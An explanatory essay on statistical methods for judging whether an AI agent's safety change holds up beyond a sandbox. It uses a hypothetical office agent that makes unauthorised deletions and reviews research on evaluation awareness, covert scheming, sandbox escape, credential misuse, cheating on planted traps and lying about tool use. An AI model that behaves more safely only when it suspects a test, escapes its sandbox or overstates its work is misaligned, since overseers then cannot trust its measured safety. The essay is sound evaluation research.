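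When AgentAssay compares two versions, the new one fails if it is significantly worse and the drop is at least as large as a margin set in advance. It passes if the drop isn't significant and the test had enough power to detect a drop that mattered. If the drop is significant but smaller than the margin, the verdict is inconclusive. This would happen if the margin were 10 points and thousands of runs established a drop of 5 points, so the team should look at the confidence interval as well as the verdict. If the office team used these rules to ask whether its instruction helped, the verdict would be inconclusive, because the p-value is 0.125 and the power is about one-third.

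Bhardwaj also adapts Abraham Wald's sequential test from the 1940s. After each run, the test calculates the ratio of the probability of the results so far for a bad agent to their probability for a good one, and it stops when the ratio is high or low enough. To distinguish an agent that succeeds 90% of the time from one that succeeds 80% of the time, the paper's formulas give an average of about 54 runs, whichever agent is being tested. A fixed test with the same error rates needs about 100. The paper's worked example gives 34 runs for the worse agent, which doesn't follow from its formula.

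A team can also stop when its estimate is precise enough, whatever the estimate is. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, describes a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that stops when the credible interval is narrower than a preset width, such as 5 points. In nine tests, it cut the number of runs by 57% to 97% and changed the scores by 0.6 points on average. This rule is much safer than stopping at a favourable result, but when failures are rare, the tool may stop before the first one occurs, because the interval is narrow when nearly every run has the same outcome. The tool therefore treats the interval as five times as wide when the estimated rate is below 1%. None of the nine tests had a rate that low, so Pilditch tested this adjustment separately.

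### Rare failures

Counting rare failures by ordinary sampling takes many runs, even with the best stopping rule. Teams can instead run risky scenarios more often than they occur in real use and then correct for the difference, a method called importance sampling.

Suppose 2% of the office agent's real tasks ask it to tidy up old records. It makes an unauthorised change in 10% of those tasks and never in the rest, so its overall failure rate is 0.2%. If the team runs 500 tasks in their natural proportions, it will see one failure on average, and none at all 37% of the time. Instead, it runs 400 tidying tasks and 100 ordinary ones, and sees 40 failures, all in tidying. Each tidying run gets a weight of 0.02/0.8, or 0.025, because tidying is 2% of real tasks but 80% of the test. Each ordinary run gets a weight of 0.98/0.2, or 4.9. The estimated failure rate is:

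(40 × 0.025 + 0 × 4.9) / 500 = 0.2%

The standard error is about 0.03 points. Reaching that with runs in natural proportions would take about 22,000 runs. To compare two versions, the team gives both the same mix of tasks and the same weights.

The estimate depends on the team knowing which tasks are risky. Suppose the agent also fails in 1 of every 200 ordinary tasks, perhaps when two users give it conflicting orders. The true failure rate is then 0.69%, more than three times the estimate. The 100 ordinary runs have a 61% chance of missing this kind of failure entirely. If they catch one, its weight of 4.9 raises the estimate to about 1.2%, which is too high. Running only tidying tasks would be worse, because the test would return about 0.2% every time and never reveal the other failures.

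*Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, by DNV, which certifies ships and industrial systems, recommends keeping part of the budget for ordinary cases for this reason. It also describes a method for finding risky conditions with a simpler statistical model, which learns where safe operation ends and picks the next tests near that boundary. The underlying paper, *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026), adds an upper limit on the failure rate that holds for a finite number of tests. In simulations of a car following another car, this limit tightened faster than with ordinary sampling. It still depends on an accurate simulator and on knowing how often each condition occurs in real use.

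Rare failures can also come from the model's own randomness, even when the request never changes. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent each of 313 harmful requests to several models 10,000 times. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B complied at least once with 74% of the requests, compared with 1.6% when it gave only its most probable answer. They also matched the brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. To do this, they adjusted the model's internal activity to make it comply more often, sampled answers from the altered model, and weighted each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one.

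The method needs access to the model's weights, and Angell and colleagues tested it on single replies rather than agents. They also found that harmless-looking rewording could greatly change the rate, in one case raising Llama's estimated chance of complying with a request about spreading xenophobia from about 1 in 8 million to 28%. A precise estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the rate for other wordings.

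If an altered model rarely produces some kind of failure that the original model does produce, the estimate will usually be too low and occasionally far too high. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) trained the altered model to produce failures more often while limiting how far it departed from the original. They estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion, though only on models with up to 2.6 billion parameters.

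*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that samples only from the original model and keeps moving the budget towards partly written answers that look likely to end in failure. A team testing an agent could try something similar by saving the sandbox when the agent opens the delete menu, continuing from there ten times, and counting each continuation as a tenth of a run.

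### How much evidence to require

The usual 5% threshold does not depend on the consequences of a wrong verdict. If L is the loss from acting on a false "safer" verdict and M is the loss from failing to act on a true one, acting is worthwhile when the probability that the verdict is true exceeds L / (L + M).

Keeping a useless instruction loses the office team a little completed work, while dropping a good one makes customers lose records. L is therefore smaller than M, and even a probability below 50% that the instruction helps can justify keeping it. Suppose instead that the company wants to stop having a person approve the agent's deletions because the agent seems safer. If wrongly removing the approvals would do 99 times as much harm as needlessly keeping them, the company needs to be 99% sure that the agent is safer.

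With a uniform prior on how often the version with the instruction does better when the two versions' results differ, the retest's six wins and one loss give a 96.5% probability that the instruction helps. If a reviewer started with a 50% chance that it does nothing, the probability that it helps is about 67%. Both figures support keeping the instruction, provided the agent still finishes its work, but neither is high enough to justify removing the approvals.

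Lowering the risk of a false alarm from 5% to 1% takes about 50% more runs at the same power. In PACE, the same change raises the target wealth from 20 to 100 and the minimum number of wins from 8 to 12.

The agent could be safer with the instruction and still fail too often for the company to remove the approvals. With the instruction, it failed 4 of the 40 new scenarios, and the Wilson interval for that rate runs from 4% to 23%. Even if the company were certain the instruction helped, it would have good reason to keep a person checking the deletions.

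## Judging whether the sandbox is realistic enough for the comparison

In the retest, the office agent's failure rate fell from 22.5% to 10% on scenarios that had played no part in the change. The company still has to decide whether the rate will fall when the agent works on real customers' records. No sandbox reproduces real use exactly, but a comparison of two versions can still be valid in a quite inaccurate sandbox if the inaccuracy affects both versions equally.

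To see why, write each simulated failure rate as the real rate multiplied by a distortion factor, b:

simulated rate = b × real rate

The team wrote its scenarios to provoke failures, so b may well be large. If the old version fails in 30% of sandbox runs and 0.3% of real tasks, its b is 100. Writing the equation once for each version and dividing one by the other gives:

real rate after / real rate before = (simulated rate after / simulated rate before) × (b before / b after)

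If the change does not affect b, the last term is 1 and the distortion cancels, however large it is. The 83% reduction then carries over to real use, though nobody can work out from the sandbox alone how many real failures that prevents.

The distortion doesn't cancel if the change alters b. Suppose the sandbox gave the right rate for the old version, so b was 1, but the instruction made the agent better at spotting tests. The agent became more careful in the sandbox than in real use, and b fell to 0.5. The simulated rates are still 30% and 5%, but the real ones are 30% and 10%, so the instruction prevented two-thirds of the failures rather than the five-sixths measured in the sandbox.

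A reviewer who doesn't know b can still calculate the factor by which it would have to fall to explain the whole result, by dividing the simulated rate before the change by the simulated rate after it. For the team's first test this is 30/5, so the instruction would be useless in real use only if it had cut b to a sixth of its earlier value. For the retest it is 22.5/10, so b would have to fall by a little more than half.

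b can also change when the agent never suspects a test. *A Framework for Eval Awareness* calls this evaluation-deployment mismatch, where the model takes the test for real work but the test doesn't accurately model the work it ends up doing. If half of the office agent's real failures come from situations that the sandbox lacks, so that the real reduction is about 42% instead of 83%, b drops from 100 to about 29. More varied scenarios would reduce this problem, but they wouldn't help if the agent recognised all of them as tests.

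How realistic the sandbox needs to be also depends on the kind of change. If the team removes the agent's delete tool, the agent can't use it inside or outside the sandbox, whether or not it suspects a test. An instruction makes the comparison riskier, because the agent may follow it more carefully when it suspects that somebody is checking. Further training is riskier still because it can change how well the model recognises tests, as can moving to a newer model. OpenAI warns that a test environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next, because stronger models are better at noticing inconsistent tool responses, synthetic data and obstacles that seem planted.

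### When the agent recognises the test

Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested evaluation awareness. Let a be the share of sandbox runs in which the agent recognises the test, v its failure rate in those runs, and u its failure rate in the others. Then:

simulated rate = (1 − a) × u + a × v

If v equals u, awareness has no effect on the result, so a rise in awareness doesn't prove that a comparison is distorted. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) calls this lack of effect evaluation invariance. Anthropic's constitution asks for it by telling Claude to behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested.

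Suppose, though, that the office agent never fails when it recognises a test, and that in the retest it recognised the test in 10% of runs without the instruction and 30% of runs with it. Dividing each simulated failure rate by the share of runs in which the agent did not recognise the test gives u. Without the instruction, u is 22.5%/0.9, or 25%, and with it, u is 10%/0.7, or 14.3%. If real tasks never look like tests to the agent, the instruction prevents 43% of failures in real use, compared with 56% in the sandbox. This calculation assumes that the agent is as likely to recognise a scenario it would have failed as one it would have passed.

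### The anti-scheming training of o3

OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, ran into this problem in 2025 while measuring scheming. They define scheming as pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing some other agenda, and they measured it by counting covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task.

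OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports on training versions of o3 and o4-mini to read a short list of principles and reason about them before acting. The principles forbid covert actions and require the model to refuse and raise the problem with a person if it can't comply. The training used a narrow set of situations that gave the model a reason to break rules secretly. Different researchers, using different methods, built the 26 test evaluations, which included more than 180 environments. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

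In Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), the test environments were so unlike the training ones that overfitting is a poor explanation for the improvement. But the models also became more likely to explicitly discuss being evaluated in the reasoning they write before acting. The share of reasoning that did so rose from 2.3% to 4.5% for o3 and from 0.9% to 5.5% for o4-mini.

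To learn whether this awareness affected behaviour, the researchers edited o3's reasoning. Covert actions became more common when they removed the parts about being evaluated and less common when they inserted such reasoning. This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers controlled which reasoning mentioned being tested.

The experiments show that awareness of being tested reduces covert actions in o3, but how much of the improvement it explains also depends on how often the trained model recognises a test. OpenAI and Apollo Research both say that awareness may explain part of the reduction, but neither estimates how much. If the published percentages for awareness and covert actions cover the same runs, they give a rough upper limit. After training, o3 took covert actions in 0.4% of runs and mentioned a test in 4.5%. Even if every run that mentioned a test would otherwise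 have ended in a covert action, the rate would have been 4.9%, which is 62% below the original 13%. For o4-mini, the same calculation gives 5.8%, a third below its original 8.7%.

That worst case is very unlikely. If awareness occurred equally often in runs that would have failed and runs that wouldn't, correcting for it would raise o3's final rate only from 0.4% to about 0.42%. Spoken awareness therefore casts serious doubt on only a small part of o3's gain. The limit does not cover awareness that the models didn't write down. Evenly spread awareness of either kind could explain the whole fall only if the trained o3 recognised about 97% of its runs as tests and the untrained o3 recognised none.

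OpenAI found a smaller improvement in conversations that resemble real ChatGPT use, which gives more reason for caution. A typical deception there is claiming to have fixed a user's code without having done so. The deception rate fell from 31.4% to 14.2%, a 55% reduction, compared with 97% for o3's covert actions in the test environments. If both tests measured the same behaviour, b would have fallen by a factor of about 15, but they don't, and OpenAI warns that the two reductions are not directly comparable. It says it doesn't fully understand why the second was smaller and names awareness as one possible reason. Another is that training against secret rule-breaking may do less to stop a chatbot overstating its work.

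Evaluation awareness can also rise when nobody is trying to make a model safer. Apollo Research compared an early and a late version of a model from an OpenAI training run aimed only at capabilities, and the share of samples that mentioned an evaluation rose from 2.0% to 20.6%. Suppose both versions fail 30% of the runs in which they don't mention an evaluation and none of the others. The measured failure rate would then drop from 29.4% to 23.8%, or by about a fifth, with no real improvement in safety.

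OpenAI raises the worse possibility that training against scheming might teach a model to hide it better, which would look the same from outside as a real reduction. To imitate a model that already had a bad goal, the researchers trained o4-mini to sabotage its successor and then gave it the anti-scheming training. This largely suppressed the sabotage, though further attempts to provoke sabotage still found cases. The researchers did not make the model resist the second round of training, so the experiment provides little evidence about a model that would resist.

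### Models that do worse in the test

Awareness of being tested doesn't always make a model look safer. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in a safety test with the same models in comparable real situations, taken from anonymised records of Codex use. The test measured whether an agent respects a warning that it meets partway through a long task. All six models respected warnings less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

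A difference that large between models could badly distort a comparison. Suppose two versions of an agent both ignore 30% of real warnings, but one has a gap of 10 points and the other 37. In the test, they would ignore 40% and 67% of warnings, so the first would appear to ignore about 40% fewer warnings than the second, even though the two are equally safe.

The models that scored better in the test also tended to do better in real use. OpenAI takes this as a sign that the test is still useful for comparing models. That seems fair, although the comparison covered just six models and the test cases were only an approximate match for real ones. This evidence is also weaker support for a small gain between two versions than for a large one.

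Models mentioned a test in their reasoning in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones, so agents sometimes suspect a test even when they are doing real work. The kind of test they suspected mattered more. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but 22.8% of the time when they guessed that it was about resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. An agent that mistakes a genuine warning for a prompt injection has a reason to ignore it.

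Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the agents. Telling an agent only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Naming the correct objective raised its success rate substantially, and naming a wrong one lowered it. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* found a similar pattern in the open model Qwen3-32B. The model complied 24 to 46 points more often when its reasoning treated a request as a test of its ability to follow instructions than when it treated the request as a test of its boundaries.

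This matters for the office team because its instruction may reveal what the sandbox is testing. Without the instruction, an agent that suspects a test may guess that the team wants to see whether it can finish a difficult job, and delete records to finish it. With the instruction, it can guess that the test is about permission. Its failure rate in the sandbox would then fall both because of the instruction itself and because of this guess. Only the first effect would carry over to ordinary work, where the agent rarely wonders what is being tested. So b could fall a long way even if the agent recognised tests as often as before.

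### Claude models in weakened sandboxes

Anthropic published a large improvement of this kind when it released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. It tested its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox with more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios. The rate was 39% for Mythos 5, 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5.

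The gap between 3.1% and 3.3% is within sampling error, since each rate has a standard error of about 0.4 points. The fall from 39% to 3.1% is far too large to be chance, and b would have to fall by a factor of nearly 13 to explain all of it. But of all the recent Claude models, Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 (the same model with stricter safeguards) most often voiced a suspicion that they were in a test. In Anthropic's view, this leaves their behaviour in real use less predictable.

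*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes an Anthropic test that gives agents routine tasks in deliberately flawed sandboxes, where something outside, such as a password or an important file, would help them finish. The newer Claude models still reached outside in a fifth to a third of scenarios. The test separately counts misaligned use, where the agent uses what it found in a way that no reasonable reading of the task permits. According to Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe*, misaligned use fell from 25.8% for Mythos 5 and 12.7% for Mythos 5.1 to between 0.6% and 1.6% for four newer models. Over the same versions, the share of scenarios in which the model's reasoning raised the possibility of a test rose from 29% and 36% for the two older models to between 43% and 67% for the newer ones.

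The calculation used for o3 can't settle this case. If a suspicious model never misuses anything, and suspicion is unrelated to how tempting the scenario is, the newer models would misuse things in at most 1.6%/0.33, or about 5%, of scenarios where they suspect nothing. That is still far below the older models' rates. But models probably grow suspicious most often in the most obvious traps, which may be the scenarios where the older models misused things. Since the newer models were suspicious in up to 67% of scenarios, suspicion could in principle account for the whole fall in misuse.

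O'Rahilly and Kaviani say they can't tell whether the models are more cautious because they suspect a test or because of how Anthropic trained them. Infobae's *Anthropic puso trampas a sus agentes de IA para ver si escapan* (2026) reports that Anthropic credits part of the fall to training that discourages crossing boundaries but says this doesn't fully explain the result for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic also says the rates do not estimate how often such misuse happens in real use.

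Adding a description of the sandbox and six rules to the models' instructions cut the number of times the models reached outside the sandbox by 68% to 96%. This is close to what the office team did, and it leaves the same uncertainty. An agent can learn from the rules what its operators allow, which should help anywhere, but in a sandbox with a trap it may also learn what the trap is for.

### Measuring whether a model recognises the sandbox

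The most direct measure is how often a model brings up the possibility of a test without being asked. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured this in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*. They gave models the role of a research assistant inside an AI company and watched for sabotage of safety research. A second model searched the transcripts for mentions of testing, and people checked the ones it flagged. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility in 26.5% of cases without extended reasoning and 36.3% with it. A preview of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 12.7% and 17.1%, respectively.

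These numbers are easy to misread. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but the researchers couldn't see its full reasoning, so the zero is weak evidence that it didn't suspect one. A model that mentions a test may not believe it is in one, and the models often raised the idea and later reasoned confidently as if the work were real. The rates also depend on which attempts are counted. The Institute used another model to play the user and the tools, and that model could rewind the conversation and try another approach if the tested model became suspicious. Souly and colleagues therefore reported awareness in the final attempt, in any attempt and as an average over attempts. When two versions are compared, the one that voices suspicion more often will get more fresh attempts, so counting only the final one could hide the difference.

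The second measure is to ask the model directly which transcripts are tests. Souly and colleagues showed a model two transcripts, one from real work and one from a test, and asked which was more likely to be the test. They also gave the model a single transcript as if it had just finished that work, and asked whether it had been a test. The real transcripts came from the Institute's own use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. When the simulated environment contained ordinary tasks summarised from those transcripts, the best model picked the test correctly only 62% of the time, and most did worse than guessing. When the environment contained the sabotage scenarios, the models could tell it from real work.

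The two results show that a model can recognise a test from its environment, such as fake-looking tool responses, or from the task itself. The Institute had largely fixed the first problem by copying how Claude Code makes its requests and describes its tools. It could do less about the second, because the models noticed that the sabotage scenarios were unusually sensitive, and few companies give models such work. Souly and colleagues argue that this matters less if the same tasks will come up in real use, because the model will be just as suspicious there. The office team has an easier problem than the Institute, since tidying invoices is an ordinary job. If its agent becomes suspicious, the cause is probably the records, the user's messages or an overly obvious trap.

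Asking a model whether it is being tested and counting how often it mentions tests unprompted can give opposite results. The Opus 4.5 preview mentioned tests about half as often as Sonnet 4.5, but when asked, it was 2 to 3 points better at telling sabotage scenarios from real work in some settings. A reviewer who only counted mentions would conclude that the newer model was easier to fool.

The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes a larger test of this ability, with 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and nine models. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work, where people scored 0.996. The clues that models mentioned included artificial web pages and familiar formatting, and some models recognised particular benchmarks by name.

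All of the models said "test" too often, so the share of sandbox transcripts that a model calls a test is uninformative by itself. The team should subtract the share of real transcripts that the model calls a test. If the office agent's model says "test" for 30 of 40 sandbox transcripts and 24 of 40 real ones, the gap is 75% minus 60%, or 15 points, and the sandbox is fairly convincing. If it says "test" for only 4 of the real ones, the gap is 65 points, and the sandbox needs to be more realistic. The team should measure the gap for both the old and new versions, because the comparison is threatened if the gap differs between them.

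Both measures miss awareness that a model has but doesn't express. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* examined open models in scenarios designed to tempt agents into harmful acts and found almost no stated awareness in most of them. It instead used probes that try to read awareness from the models' internal activity. Awareness depended more on how plausible the task was than on how realistic the surrounding scenario was. Removing instructions that asked a model to reflect on its own thinking eliminated awareness even in capable models, so a reviewer should check whether the sandbox prompt contains such instructions that the real product lacks.

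Anthropic applied a similar method to Mythos 5.2. According to cheema, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that awareness of a test appeared to shape a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema rightly objects that Anthropic doesn't report which way the choices went or by how much. A model becoming more careful or guessing the wrong objective would raise the 43% in either case, but the two would distort a failure rate in opposite directions.

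Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic thinks its models may recognise evaluations more consistently than its researchers currently believe, so measures of this awareness may miss some of it. Low measured awareness is therefore weak evidence that a sandbox is realistic, while high measured awareness is good evidence of a problem.

### Why aware and unaware runs are hard to compare

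Once the team knows which runs mention a test, it can compare their failure rate with that of the other runs. This comparison takes no extra work, but it is confounded because the scenarios that make an agent suspicious also differ in other ways.

Suppose the team has 100 runs of blatant traps and 100 of mild ones, and awareness of being tested has no effect on behaviour. The agent fails 40% of the blatant traps and 5% of the mild ones. It mentions a test in 80% of the blatant runs and 20% of the mild ones. The 100 runs that mention a test then contain 33 failures, 32 of them from blatant traps. The other 100 runs contain 12, so awareness seems to nearly triple the failure rate. With a different mix of scenarios, awareness could seem to reduce failures just as strongly.

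Discarding the runs that mention a test does not solve the problem. Suppose the old version never mentions a test and fails 45 of the 200 runs, or 22.5%. The new version behaves identically but mentions tests as often as in the example. It fails 12% of the runs the team keeps, so the failure rate appears to have nearly halved even though only what the agent says has changed.

Comparing aware and unaware runs of the same scenario controls for differences between scenarios but not between runs. An agent that reasons at length is more likely both to mention a test and to notice that it lacks permission. Hsu and Arnesen's figures of 61.3% and 22.8% have this weakness, so their other experiment, in which they told agents the objective, matters more.

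The comparison also fails when the model is aware in nearly every run. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. At that rate, 500 runs would leave only about 20 for the unaware group, and those 20 would probably be unusual in other ways.

### Changing the realism and running both versions again

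A better approach is to vary how realistic the sandbox looks, run both versions at each level of realism, and see whether the gain changes. The easiest way to do this is to make the sandbox less realistic by adding a sentence that says it is a test. In the LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tried this on two Claude models in an environment with an obvious way to cheat. The added sentence said the environment was part of a benchmark measuring how agents behave.

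| | Cheating without the sentence | Cheating with the sentence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |
| Relative reduction from 5.1 to 5.2 | 40% | 87% |

One sentence more than doubled the apparent improvement, because it affected the newer model far more than the older one. This is a direct observation of b changing between two versions. peralice calls the work tentative because it took a couple of days and this comparison used one environment. The result also seems to conflict with Hsu and Arnesen's finding that mentioning an evaluation made no significant difference. But the two studies used different models, and a sentence about measuring behaviour reveals more of the objective than just saying that an evaluation is under way.

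peralice also checked an ordinary programming task whose scoring had exploitable flaws but which nobody had built as a trap. Fable 5.2 exploited the flaws. On a wider set of deliberate traps, it had cheated about a third as often as Opus 5.5. peralice's impression is that the two models lie, overclaim and exploit weak scoring to a similar extent, and that Fable 5.2 mainly cheats less where the trap is recognisable. A reviewer can borrow this idea by asking for results on tasks where the failure is possible but nobody planted a temptation.

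If the office team adds a sentence saying that its sandbox is a test and the gain stays the same, the agent may behave the same whether or not it expects a test, or it may have already recognised the sandbox as one. The second explanation is quite likely for a model that considers the possibility of a test in 96% of cases, and the team could only distinguish the two by using a more realistic sandbox.

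To make the sandbox more realistic, the team can start by asking the agent's model why a transcript looks like a test. The answer might include customers called "Test Company", records that all have the same creation date, or a search tool that finds a file which the next tool says doesn't exist. The team can also give the agent a morning of ordinary requests with one risky request among them. Some developers start from recorded real conversations, though OpenAI found that inconsistent simulated tool responses can still reveal that the conversation is simulated. After any of these changes, the team has to run both versions again, because the old version's result from the old sandbox has a different b.

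Measuring how the gain changes with realism takes many runs. Suppose the instruction cuts failures by 12.5 points in the original sandbox and by half as much in a more realistic copy. If the two versions' results differ on 17.5% of scenarios, as in the retest, detecting the difference between the two gains 80% of the time would take about 650 scenarios, each run on both versions in both sandboxes. Fewer would be needed if scenarios behaved similarly in the two sandboxes. With 40 scenarios, the team could miss the change even if the gain disappeared completely in the more realistic copy.

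The team can learn more from those 40 by reading the agent's reasons for leaving a record alone. If its stated reason in the realistic copy is that the user never gave permission, that reason will also apply in a real office. If its stated reason is that the situation looks like a test, the team should not expect the same restraint there. The written reasoning may omit what drove the decision, but a run that passes only after the agent mentions a test should count for less than one that passes because the agent looked for permission and found none.

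## Checking simulated rates against real use

A more realistic sandbox gives a reviewer fewer reasons for doubt, but nobody can know how far its failure rates are from the real ones without measuring both. The most convincing way to compare them is for the company to write down the failure rate it expects on real tasks and freeze the grader before releasing the new version, then use that grader to measure the real rate after release.

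Suppose the old version of the office agent has worked on real records for some months, with a person approving each change before it takes effect, and has failed in 0.3% of tasks. Blocked changes count as failures, so the company can measure this rate without losing records. In the retest, the instruction cut simulated failures from 22.5% to 10%. If the real rate falls in the same proportion, the new version will fail in 0.3% × 10/22.5, or about 0.13%, of real tasks. The retest was small, so chance alone gives this forecast a 95% range of about 0.06% to 0.32%, which includes the old rate of 0.3% and so no improvement. The company should record the range with the forecast, because without it almost any result can seem close.

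### What engineers mean by validation

In engineering, validation means comparing a simulation with the real system. The US National Research Council's *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012), a standard text on the subject, treats validation as measuring how far a simulation differs from reality, rather than passing or failing it. Validation is well defined only for a stated quantity and use, because a simulation can be accurate about one quantity and badly wrong about another. It also covers only the conditions in which people have observed the real system.

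The American Society of Mechanical Engineers turned these ideas into a procedure for medical devices in its 2018 V&V 40 standard, and Viceconti, Pappalardo and colleagues explain the procedure in *In silico trials* (2021). The developer starts with the decision to be made and defines the part the simulation will play in it, called the context of use. The developer then judges the risk of relying on the simulation, which depends on how much the decision rests on it and how much harm a wrong decision would do. A higher risk calls for stronger evidence. Finally, the developer asks how close the validation conditions were to the context of use. For example, engineers might check a simulation of how bone changes around a hip implant against strain measurements on a synthetic bone, although the real question concerns patients with many different anatomies. Viceconti and colleagues insist that validation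 requires real measurements.

These standards don't cover an office sandbox directly. The US FDA's guidance on the same subject, *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023), applies to physics-based and mechanistic models, and no equation describes how an agent treats an ambiguous request. But the principles still apply. If the company finds that its sandbox predicts unauthorised changes to invoices, it has validated the sandbox only for that failure, on invoices, with the current model. It needs separate checks for leaked emails and payroll, and has to check again when the model changes. As with the number of runs, removing the approvals calls for stronger evidence than keeping the instruction.

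### Replaying real conversations with a new model

OpenAI has tested a simulation in this way on a large scale. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe a method with five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the model now in use, and cut each one off after one of the user's messages.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
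3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has catalogued yet.
4. Freeze a grader for each kind of misbehaviour and measure how often it occurs. This rate is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and report how far off the forecasts were.

The conversations come from ordinary use, so the simulated rates are direct estimates of real ones. The office team's scenarios can't provide such estimates because they are deliberately tempting. Real conversations also look less like tests. GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, while it classified nearly all transcripts from traditional tests that way.

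The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about tool use, and a GPT-5 grader judged only the final reply. The researchers left out business accounts, conversations with attached files and users who hadn't agreed to this use of their data, so the results are validated only for the remaining traffic.

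They compared the forecasts with two simpler methods. One was OpenAI's existing test, Challenging Prompts, which uses real prompts that made earlier models misbehave and covers nine kinds of disallowed content. The other was to assume that each rate would match the previous model's.

The simulation and the existing test, Challenging Prompts, were compared on 13 cases in which the real rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least 1.5 times. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of them (92%), and Challenging Prompts did so in 7 (54%). Three of Challenging Prompts' misses involved extremist content, where it found no violations by either model and so predicted no change. On the other ten cases, the simulation was right nine times and Challenging Prompts seven times. The simulation is probably better, but 13 cases from three releases are weak evidence for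 the size of the gap. Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the simulation got the direction of these larger changes right 84% of the time.

A forecast that assumed no change from the previous model's rates was harder to beat. For GPT-5.4, the simulated rate was closer to the real one for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but over all 20 the simulation did no better than the old rates (p = 0.66). A few common behaviours largely decided this result. Lying about tools rose from 65 to 207 per 100,000 replies, close to the simulation's forecast of 198. But the simulation forecast that fabricated facts would fall from 268 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 to 127, and they rose to 322. When a rate barely changes between models, as many did here, the old rate is an excellent forecast, and any error in the simulation makes its forecast worse than the old rate.

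The largest miss was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. GPT-5.2's real rate had been 11.0, so the forecast implied a more than sixfold drop, whereas the behaviour became about three times as common.

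OpenAI registered its first GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release, then improved the simulation and registered new predictions on 20 April, after the release. Nobody on the team looked at the real rates until the next day, so the outcomes couldn't have influenced those predictions. But the original forecasts are what OpenAI would have had on release day, and they did not significantly beat either simpler method. The final figures also include corrections that the researchers made after seeing the outcomes, and the researchers say that the advantage over Challenging Prompts in predicting exact rates (p = 0.047) is therefore not confirmatory. A reviewer should ask for the registration and revision history of any forecast.

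### Separating the sources of error

A forecast can miss because the simulated environment differs from the real one or because people use the new model differently. Williams and colleagues separated the two by simulating GPT-5.4 twice, once on conversations from GPT-5.2's time and once on conversations from its own:

- The gap between GPT-5.4's simulated rate on its own conversations and its real rate is the environment error, since the model and the traffic are the same.
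- The gap between its simulated rates on the two sets of conversations is the traffic error, since the model and the environment are the same.

The largest errors came mostly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect that the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the real product, which they have since fixed. The environment error and the remaining error can also partly cancel, so an accurate forecast doesn't prove that the simulation is accurate.

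The office company can measure environment error before release. It can rerun the old version on sandbox copies of tasks that version has already done in real use, then compare the failure rates. It can measure traffic error only after release, because people may give a more careful agent different work.

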